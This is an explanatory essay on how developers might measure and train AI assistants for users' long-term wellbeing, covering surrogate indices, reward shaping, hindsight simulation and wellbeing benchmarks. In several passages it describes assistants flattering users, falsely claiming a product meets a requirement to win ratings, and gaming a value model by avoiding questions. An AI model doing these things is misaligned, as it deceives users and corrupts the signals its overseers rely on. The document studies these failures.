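A control group can separate a product's effect on wellbeing from outside influences such as the season, because people without the product can answer the same questionnaire. This doesn't work for endorsement, since people who never used Sora can't say whether it improved their lives. A company can instead assign users to two versions at random and compare the share who endorse each. If 62 per cent endorse one version and 58 per cent the other, the season won't explain the gap, because it affected both groups.

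However, a version that is better at persuading people that it has helped them could win this comparison without helping them more. The company should therefore measure wellbeing in the same trial. If endorsement rises and wellbeing doesn't, users may value something the wellbeing questionnaire doesn't measure, such as progress on a novel, or the assistant may have persuaded them to think well of it. Reading conversations from volunteers could help the company tell which explanation is right.

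### Who decides when the two conflict?

Even if the later verdict were reliable, a developer would still have to decide what to do when it conflicts with what the user wants now. Altman's Sora post includes the six-month test and a promise to help users achieve their long-term goals. But Altman also wrote that if someone truly just wants to "doom scroll and be angry", OpenAI will help with that, because it doesn't want to be paternalistic about what counts as time well spent. A user who did this every evening might well look back on the six months with regret, and Altman didn't explain which judgement OpenAI would follow.

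OpenAI faced a version of this conflict in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some found the new model cold and mourned the old one. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

Many of the protesters had used GPT-4o for months, had now tried the alternative, and believed that their lives were better with the old model. Altman would soon ask Sora's users for a similar judgement. The protest could also be interpreted as showing how unhealthy the attachment had become, and that OpenAI should have kept to its decision. But if a company dismisses users' judgement because they are attached, no judgement in favour of the model could ever count, since each one would be treated as further proof of attachment.

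The company needs evidence that doesn't depend on how people feel about the model. There is good reason to believe a user who likes GPT-4o's warmth and also sleeps well and sees friends, but less if the user has stopped seeing other people. The protest can't show how many users were in either position, because people who didn't mind the change had no reason to write about it.

Anderson and colleagues take the charge of paternalism seriously and give a three-part answer. The first part is to give users a choice. They propose keeping the ordinary assistant and adding at least one widely available mode that aims at long-term wellbeing, which users would have to turn on. Users could also choose a role for the assistant: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them.

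The second part is that the assistant should briefly explain why it is pushing back, citing the evidence or the user's stated goals. For example, it might suggest waiting until morning to send an angry message because the user has said they regret messages they send at night. Giving reasons also helps with the problem of influence, because a user can examine and reject an argument more easily than a slant they haven't noticed.

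The third is the right to override the assistant, change the goal or leave the mode. This right has a practical benefit as well as a moral one, because people sometimes resist heavy-handed guidance.

These safeguards work well for users who know that their impulses and plans conflict. Someone can turn on the coach on a calm Sunday to guide how the assistant behaves late on Tuesday night. But an instant override lets them cancel it on Tuesday, exactly when it was supposed to help. A developer could offer a setting that delays leaving the mode until the next morning. Because the user would have chosen the delay in advance, it would be like giving a friend your car keys before a party.

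Opt-in modes do much less for people who don't think they have a problem. A user whom the assistant has convinced of a conspiracy theory is unlikely to ask for a coach. Most people also leave settings as they are, so the developer still decides how the assistant treats them by choosing the default. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and interface wording can steer people even when they are formally free to choose, and they want these audited too.

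Some apparent conflicts between what users want at the time and what they would endorse on reflection are not real. Anderson and colleagues cite a press account of a user who became consumed by a story with a chatbot over several days, losing sleep and neglecting food. The user asked for sanity checks and admitted to mounting stress, but the assistant worked these messages into the story and continued it. Pushing back would have given the user what they asked for at the time.

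The hardest cases are users who show the same signs but insist that they are fine. For them, Anderson and colleagues propose gradual steps instead of a refusal. The assistant would slow the conversation down, point out the pattern it detects, ask whether the user wants a different mode, and then suggest outside support more firmly. The user could still ignore all of this, so someone with impaired judgement might make the final decision. To prevent that, a developer would have to let the assistant overrule users it classifies as unwell, and it would sometimes overrule people who were right that they were fine.

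## Can a result that arrives weeks later train a model?

A developer may trust a late result, such as users' wellbeing after a month or their judgment in hindsight, but training still has to score individual replies. By the time users answer a survey, they may have read hundreds of replies, and most of what happened to them that month had nothing to do with the assistant. Working out which replies caused the result is the credit-assignment problem. According to Anderson and colleagues, feedback becomes sparser and noisier as the delay grows, and training gradually shifts towards whatever signal is plentiful.

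### How approval outweighs a late result

An invented example shows how unequal the two signals can be. Suppose some of an assistant's answers are more reassuring than the facts justify, and this trait raises approval by 0.2 standard deviations but lowers wellbeing a month later by 0.02. The company has a million approval ratings and 20,000 replies to a follow-up survey, and half the answers in each set show the trait.

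With N observations split evenly, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a difference due to chance) is 2/√N standard deviations. So the two effects, measured in standard errors, are

approval: 0.2 ÷ (2/√1,000,000) = 0.2 ÷ 0.002 = 100

wellbeing: 0.02 ÷ (2/√20,000) ≈ 0.02 ÷ 0.014 ≈ 1.4

The effect on approval is clear, but chance often produces differences as large as the one in wellbeing. If the company checked 1,000 harmless traits, about 80 would look at least this harmful.

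The example also gives the survey an advantage by assuming that reassuring answers were assigned at random. In ordinary logs, people who are already struggling probably ask for more reassurance, so the trait would look more harmful than it is.

Giving wellbeing more weight doesn't solve the problem. If the reward is approval plus w times wellbeing, the trait changes the reward by 0.2 − 0.02w on average, so w has to exceed 10 for training to discourage the trait. But a larger weight also multiplies the noise. With w at 15, the expected total is −0.1 and its standard error is 0.21, so training would still reward the trait about one time in three. It would also push many harmless traits up or down at random.

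A company could collect more replies, but it would need about 80,000 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this one effect. Otherwise it has to get more information from each late result or keep approval from outweighing that result.

### Predicting the result from early signs

A company can predict a late result instead of waiting for it. Online platforms do this with a surrogate index, a model that predicts a long-term outcome from short-term measurements. As *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) explains, the company fits the model to data from past users whose short-term measurements and long-term outcomes it knows. In a new experiment, it uses the model to predict each user's outcome, then compares the predictions between groups. For an assistant, the short-term measurements might include whether the user's problem was solved after a day and their mood after a week.

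In the notation of *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), slightly simplified, the index is

μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

where Y is the late result, S is the early signs, X is what the company knew about the user beforehand, and E means the average among users with those values. The method needs three assumptions:

- **Random assignment.** Chance decides which version each user gets, at least among users with the same X.
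- **Surrogacy.** Among users with the same S and X, the version they had makes no further difference to the late result.
- **Comparability.** Early signs predict late results in the new experiment just as they did in the past data.

The surrogacy assumption is hard to defend for AI assistants. Two versions of an assistant might leave users equally cheerful after a week, even though one has encouraged some users to break with a friend they will miss in three months. If the early measures don't include friendships, the index will give both versions the same score.

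The prediction can even get the direction of the effect wrong. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that strongly increases early engagement among subscribers who are unlikely to leave and slightly decreases it among those who are likely to leave. As a result, average engagement rises while long-term retention falls.

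Early results are often good enough for choosing between finished versions of a product. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examined tests at Netflix. In 95 per cent of experiments, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities.

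A surrogate index can also help choose how to treat individual customers, which is closer to training a model. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared policies learned from different measures of revenue. A policy learned directly from one to six months of revenue did not do detectably better than the existing policy. Estimates from the surrogate index, however, soon matched those from 18 months of actual revenue.

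These outcomes are all commercial, and companies record revenue and subscriptions automatically. Wellbeing is harder to predict because the past data would have to come from surveys. Predictions of it may also be biased. Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month experiment at Pandora, a music service, in which predictions from non-experimental data were often wrong about the long-term effects of advertising, and sometimes about their direction. Workshop participants preferred to learn the link between early and late results from many long experiments, but few platforms have these. Platforms also tend to stop experiments that are going badly, so they have less evidence about how early signs predict harm.

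Participants found that elaborate indices often do little or no better than a short-term measure of the outcome itself. So a developer interested in wellbeing after six months might do best to ask users the same wellbeing questions after one or two weeks, rather than combine dozens of behavioural signals.

Using the index as a reward is riskier. One participant gave the example of a platform that learns from past experiments that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60. It then sends users a notification every seven days, which raises day-7 engagement so that it no longer predicts day-60 engagement. Reinforcement learning could find such tricks without anyone thinking of them.

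### Scoring a conversation before it ends

A surrogate index scores users, but training requires scores for individual replies. A value model can supply them by predicting the eventual result at each point in a conversation. Suppose it predicts later wellbeing of 5.0 out of 7 when the user writes the first message, 5.1 after the assistant's first reply and 4.9 after the second. The first reply scores +0.1 and the second −0.2, and the developer can assign both scores without waiting for the survey.

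The value model still has to learn from survey replies. If 20,000 replies are too noisy to show the harm that reassurance causes, the model will probably fail to detect it too. The model is most useful when something in the conversation strongly predicts the result, such as a user mentioning that they have booked a doctor's appointment.

The value model's predictions can also stop being valid once the assistant changes. Suppose the old assistant usually asked people about their week, so a conversation with no mention of loneliness suggested that the user wasn't lonely. An assistant trained to raise the prediction could learn not to ask. Users would be just as lonely, but the value model would rate their conversations more highly. This kind of gaming is why Meta's researchers didn't reward predicted user behaviour directly.

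The developers of Ash, a mental-health assistant, already train it on a prediction of whether a user will return, but a user can return without getting better.

A more cautious option is to use the predictions as hints that supplement a reward. In potential-based shaping, the developer adds an extra reward at each step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the conversation before the step and s′ is the conversation after it. Φ, the potential, is a score for how promising a conversation looks. γ is a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When we add up the extra rewards over T steps, discounting each in the same way, everything in the middle cancels:

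total extra reward = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

Developers set the potential of a finished conversation to zero, which makes the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s_0). That total depends only on the conversation's starting point, so it is the same whatever the assistant writes. Shaping can therefore help training find the best behaviour sooner, but it can't change which behaviour is best.

This is reassuring if Φ is wrong, but it also means an accurate Φ can't repair a bad reward. Suppose the reward is approval at the end of a conversation, Φ accurately predicts wellbeing, and Φ starts at 0.5. With γ at 1, a two-step conversation might go as follows.

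| | Flattering assistant | Honest assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Φ after the first step | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Extra reward for the first step | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Extra reward for the last step | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Approval at the end | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Honesty scores higher on the first step, but the last step cancels that advantage, so flattery still wins by 0.4, as it would without shaping. To change the winner, the developer would have to include wellbeing in the reward. Anderson and colleagues likewise write that shaping helps with credit assignment but not with specifying the objective.

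### Comparing whole conversations

A developer can compare whole conversations, or whole months of them, instead of scoring each reply separately. The developer asks which of two conversations ended in less regret or greater clarity, and trains the assistant to produce more like the better one. The formula that turns raters' choices between replies into scores also works for conversations, where a conversation's score is the sum of its replies' scores.

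Comparing pairs of users avoids having to decide which reply did the damage, but the late labels are just as noisy. In the example of the reassuring assistant, if a user who got the trait is paired with one who didn't, the user who got it will have lower wellbeing in only 50.6 per cent of pairs, when chance alone would give 50. With 20,000 survey replies, the company can form 10,000 pairs, and the effect would be about 1.1 standard errors from zero. That is worse than the original 1.4 because each comparison records only which user did better, not by how much.

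Whole-conversation comparisons are more promising when the effect is large and appears soon. For example, a developer could ask users the next morning whether they regret a message the assistant helped them write, before much else has had time to affect the answer.

### Showing raters the consequences

A developer might not need to wait if they can simulate what would happen. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) with chatbots that advise people on what to buy, where to eat and which course to take.

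Liang and colleagues argue that people who rate advice straight away have to predict how it will turn out, and that the assistant can influence this prediction. They define the foresight value as the benefit the user expects given their beliefs after the conversation. The hindsight value is the expected benefit under a separate model of the world, which doesn't depend on what the assistant told the user.

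In one of their examples, a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Their scoring gives −1 for buying an unsuitable item, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable item, depending on whether a cheaper suitable one was available. If the chatbot falsely says that a set has 8K, the shopper may expect a score near 1 and give a high rating. In hindsight the purchase scores −1, so telling the truth is better.

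Language models simulated both the shopper and the results of the shopper's decisions. The simulated shopper talked to the chatbot, made a decision, learned whether the item met the requirement, and then said which of two chatbots had served it better. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for each kind of advice and used them to train two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. As a baseline, they trained other versions on ratings that the shopper gave before learning the outcome.

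In the shopping task, satisfaction rose throughout training on immediate ratings, while the real benefit fell below zero. Both rose when training used ratings given in hindsight. The researchers then had 200 people try the trained shopping chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
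| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people liked both chatbots about equally, so a company comparing the two by approval at that point would have missed that one of them left most users regretting their decision.

Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. On a test of whether models make things up (higher is better), the score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after hindsight training and fell to 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. Susceptibility to sycophancy barely changed.

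This is the best experimental evidence that later information can improve training, but shopping is an easy case. The simulator only had to check whether an item met a stated requirement, and the shop's records contained the answer. The people in the study pretended to have requirements they had been assigned, and the chatbots' replies were written in advance. The models are also old and very small by today's standards.

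Simulating someone's life for six months is much harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with many stages may need more sophisticated simulations. They argue that the assistant has no reason to distort its claims, even if the simulator makes mistakes, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on those claims. But consistent mistakes would still affect what the assistant learns. If the simulator is too optimistic about people who leave their jobs, training will favour advice to resign. Hindsight simulation can therefore remove an incentive to deceive users without giving the developer any new knowledge of what is good for them.

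### A mode trained for long-term wellbeing

In their August 2026 position paper, Anderson and colleagues propose an optional wellbeing mode that would change how companies train a model as well as how they evaluate it. Their example is a person who keeps asking whether someone's ambiguous behaviour signals romantic interest. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer once. After weeks of such answers, the person may have put off looking honestly at the situation, even though no single answer would have lost in a comparison with another answer.

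They arrange the possible training signals by cost.

| Signal | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Markers in each reply (cheapest) | A grader checks for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's view | Somebody has to show that the markers predict real outcomes |
| Value model | A model predicts the outcome from an unfinished conversation | The developer still has to choose the outcome |
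| Comparison of whole conversations (most expensive) | Training favours conversations that end in less regret or greater clarity | Labels take time to collect |

They want helpfulness, support, truthfulness and the user's ability to act for themselves to be separate targets instead of being combined into a single number, with explicit limits on failures such as manipulation and unjustified agreement. Such limits are one way to stop approval from overriding a weaker signal. They also want companies to disclose what each mode is optimised for and to repeat the same wellbeing tests after major updates.

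One objection is that most people already like the assistants that ordinary preference training produces, and one trained for wellbeing might be intrusive. The proposal largely avoids this by leaving the default unchanged. Another objection is that measuring long-term outcomes is too noisy and threatens privacy. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already train on proxies such as engagement, which may affect people's long-term outcomes without anyone checking. This is a good reason to start measuring those outcomes, but it doesn't make the late signal stronger.

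Interface changes are quicker and easier to control than changes to training, so others argue that companies should fix these problems only in the product. But if training has given the model a tendency to please users, a coaching mode or a break reminder will keep working against that tendency.

The paper argues for a research programme and doesn't test a trained model. If the mode is optional, people who choose it will differ from those who don't, so the company would have to randomly assign different versions to people within the mode and compare the results. These users might be unusually willing to answer follow-up surveys, but there would be fewer of them.

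### Rubrics and benchmarks as substitutes

Developers could already use the signals that are easiest to collect, such as scores from rubrics and benchmarks. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, and a benchmark applies one to a fixed set of situations. Both give a score within seconds. OpenAI's guides to sensitive conversations, which it already uses in post-training, work in a similar way. But a rubric measures an answer against somebody's theory of what is good for people, so it matters who wrote the rubric and whether the theory is right.

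HumaneBench comes from Building Humane Technology, which Rumage (2025) describes as a public benefit corporation founded in 2024. Its criteria follow the organisation's own principles, such as respecting users' attention and supporting healthy relationships. The news report *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing* says that people did some of the scoring by hand. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* reports that the researchers gave 15 models 800 prompts. Many models scored higher when told to follow humane principles, but most became harmful when told to ignore them. The scores therefore depend partly on the instructions a model is given, so a test without a product's own instructions may not show how that product behaves.

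The Flourishing AI Benchmark illustrates how much the choice of criteria matters. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), mainly from the companies Gloo and Valkyrie Intelligence, tested 28 models on 1,229 questions. They took six areas of life, including health, relationships and money, from research at Harvard. They added faith and spirituality, partly based on work by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture.

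A model's overall score is the geometric mean of its scores in the seven areas, so one weak area lowers it sharply. OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score, 72 out of 100, despite scoring only 43 on faith. Without faith, it would have scored 78.

According to the paper's breakdown, about 69 per cent of the questions have a correct answer. Many come from existing tests of subjects such as anatomy, nutrition and philosophy. For the rest, language models acting as experts grade written answers using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the advice is actionable.

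In the part with written answers about relationships, o3 scored 89 and Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, scored 83. In the part with relationship questions that have a correct answer, they scored 69 and 27. The total score therefore depends heavily on exam knowledge. The close scores on written answers mean that either the tiny model gives advice almost as good as o3's or the graders can't tell the difference.

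*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) combines 809 criteria from 26 benchmarks, including HumaneBench and the Flourishing AI Benchmark. It tested ten current models in conversations of up to six turns with simulated teenagers and adults. The models passed 68.7 per cent of the tests for desired behaviour, but only 53.1 per cent of the tests for avoiding undesired behaviour. They did worst on learning, where they often did the work for the student.

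Models avoided inviting the user to continue or come back in 1.7 per cent of the conversations that tested for it. The simulated users had instructions to push the models to fail, so models may do better in ordinary conversations. A single further question could also count as an invitation, even if it helped the user think.

Nineteen outside experts reviewed a sample of the conversations, and their majority verdict matched the automated judge's in 83.3 per cent of cases. But the judge was GPT-5.6 Luna, a related OpenAI model had written the scenarios, and the two highest-scoring models were GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna itself. Their answers may have been the best, or the judge may have scored answers that resembled its own more highly. Repeating the grading with another company's model would help to show which explanation is right.

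None of this shows that people who use a higher-scoring model do better in life. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues write that they can't know the long-term consequences of the behaviour they measure. The criteria in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) draw on sessions with more than 30 psychologists and on advice from staff at AI companies and lawyers in cases of extreme harm, but the paper doesn't claim that a single response that breaks its rules harms a user.

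The link may not be simple. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, the friendlier chatbots increased attachment but not emotional health. These chatbots claimed to have feelings and did other things that such rubrics penalise. A rubric of this kind might therefore predict attachment well but wellbeing poorly. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to chatbots that score high or low on the rubric and following them for several months.

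Until someone does this, rewarding the total score would be risky. A criterion that rewards inviting the user to reflect could teach an assistant to end every answer with a question, which would also lengthen conversations. Individual criteria are easier to defend when they penalise behaviour that is bad in itself, such as lying about having feelings or urging a teenager to keep secrets from their parents.

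### What recommender systems have learned

Social media and video platforms have more practical experience of this problem than AI companies do. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. They distinguish four places where a company can use a measure:

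- as a goal for the whole company or a team
- in a comparison over 6 to 12 months with users who don't get new features
- in a test of one or two weeks before a launch
- in the formula that ranks individual posts or videos.

The ranking formula is the closest equivalent to a reward signal, because it acts on every item. Platforms have added something other than engagement to it by surveying a small sample of users about a particular item, for example whether it was worth their time, and training a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys.

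These predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and users' real answers, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation. They can still be useful over millions of items. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predicted "worth your time" answers reduced views of misinformation by 12 per cent. But users give these answers about a single item shortly after seeing it, so the platforms have largely avoided the problem of delay.

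Wellbeing has been much harder to move. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to ranking typically shift broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its feed and found no difference in general wellbeing between users who had the change and users who had gone six months without it. Wellbeing therefore gives engineers little guidance on which changes to make, although a null result doesn't prove that a platform has no effect.

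Platforms had more success with specific problems. Hiding the number of likes on Instagram reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 per cent but did not affect general wellbeing. AI developers could likewise start with specific harms, such as messages that users regret sending.

The platforms' long experiments also show that waiting can matter, because early effects can reverse. Facebook removed some of its penalties on clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but was higher than in the comparison group after a year.

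Such reversals seem to be uncommon. Most participants at the later workshop by Sigerson and colleagues thought that early and late effects are usually in the same direction, with exceptions mainly in areas such as content quality and pricing. But both of Facebook's reversals concern use of the platform, so a company could learn from them how to keep people coming back for years without learning whether those people are better off.

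### Reward, constraint or launch criterion?

A company can use a late result, or a prediction of it, in three ways.

| Use | What the company does | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Trains the assistant to raise the predicted result | A score for every reply | The assistant finds ways to raise the prediction without helping |
| Constraint | Trains on other signals but limits a measured harm | A measure of the harm during training | The assistant finds harms that the measure misses |
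| Launch criterion | Blocks a version whose users do worse in a trial | A comparison between versions | The trial is too small or too short |

A constraint can be written as

maximise A subject to H ≤ c

where A is approval, H is how often the assistant does something harmful and c is the highest rate the company will accept. In training, the developer can reward A − λH and raise the penalty λ whenever H is above the limit. Approval can't outvote the limit however many ratings there are, because the penalty keeps growing until the assistant complies. And once H is low enough, training has little reason to keep lowering it, so a flawed measure does less damage than it would as something to maximise. But H has to be available during training, so in practice it would be something like a rubric score for unjustified agreement and not wellbeing itself.

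A company can use wellbeing directly as a launch criterion, because it doesn't have to work out which responses caused a change (credit assignment). If users of the new version have lower wellbeing than users of the old one, the company can keep the old one without finding out why.

This also makes small harms easier to detect when they occur together. Suppose a new version has ten traits that each lower wellbeing by 0.02 standard deviations, and their effects add up. In a trial with 20,000 survey replies, the effect of each trait alone would be 1.4 standard errors from zero, but their combined effect would be 14 standard errors from zero. The company wouldn't know which traits were harmful, but it could test likely ones separately, or go back to the previous version and change its training.

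However, a launch criterion starts to act like a reward if a company keeps testing versions until one passes. Suppose the company releases any version whose users do at least as well as the old version's in a trial of this size. A version that lowers wellbeing by 0.02 has about an 8 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the company tests ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 56 per cent. Requiring each version that passes to pass a second trial with different users would cut that to about 6 per cent, but add another month's wait.
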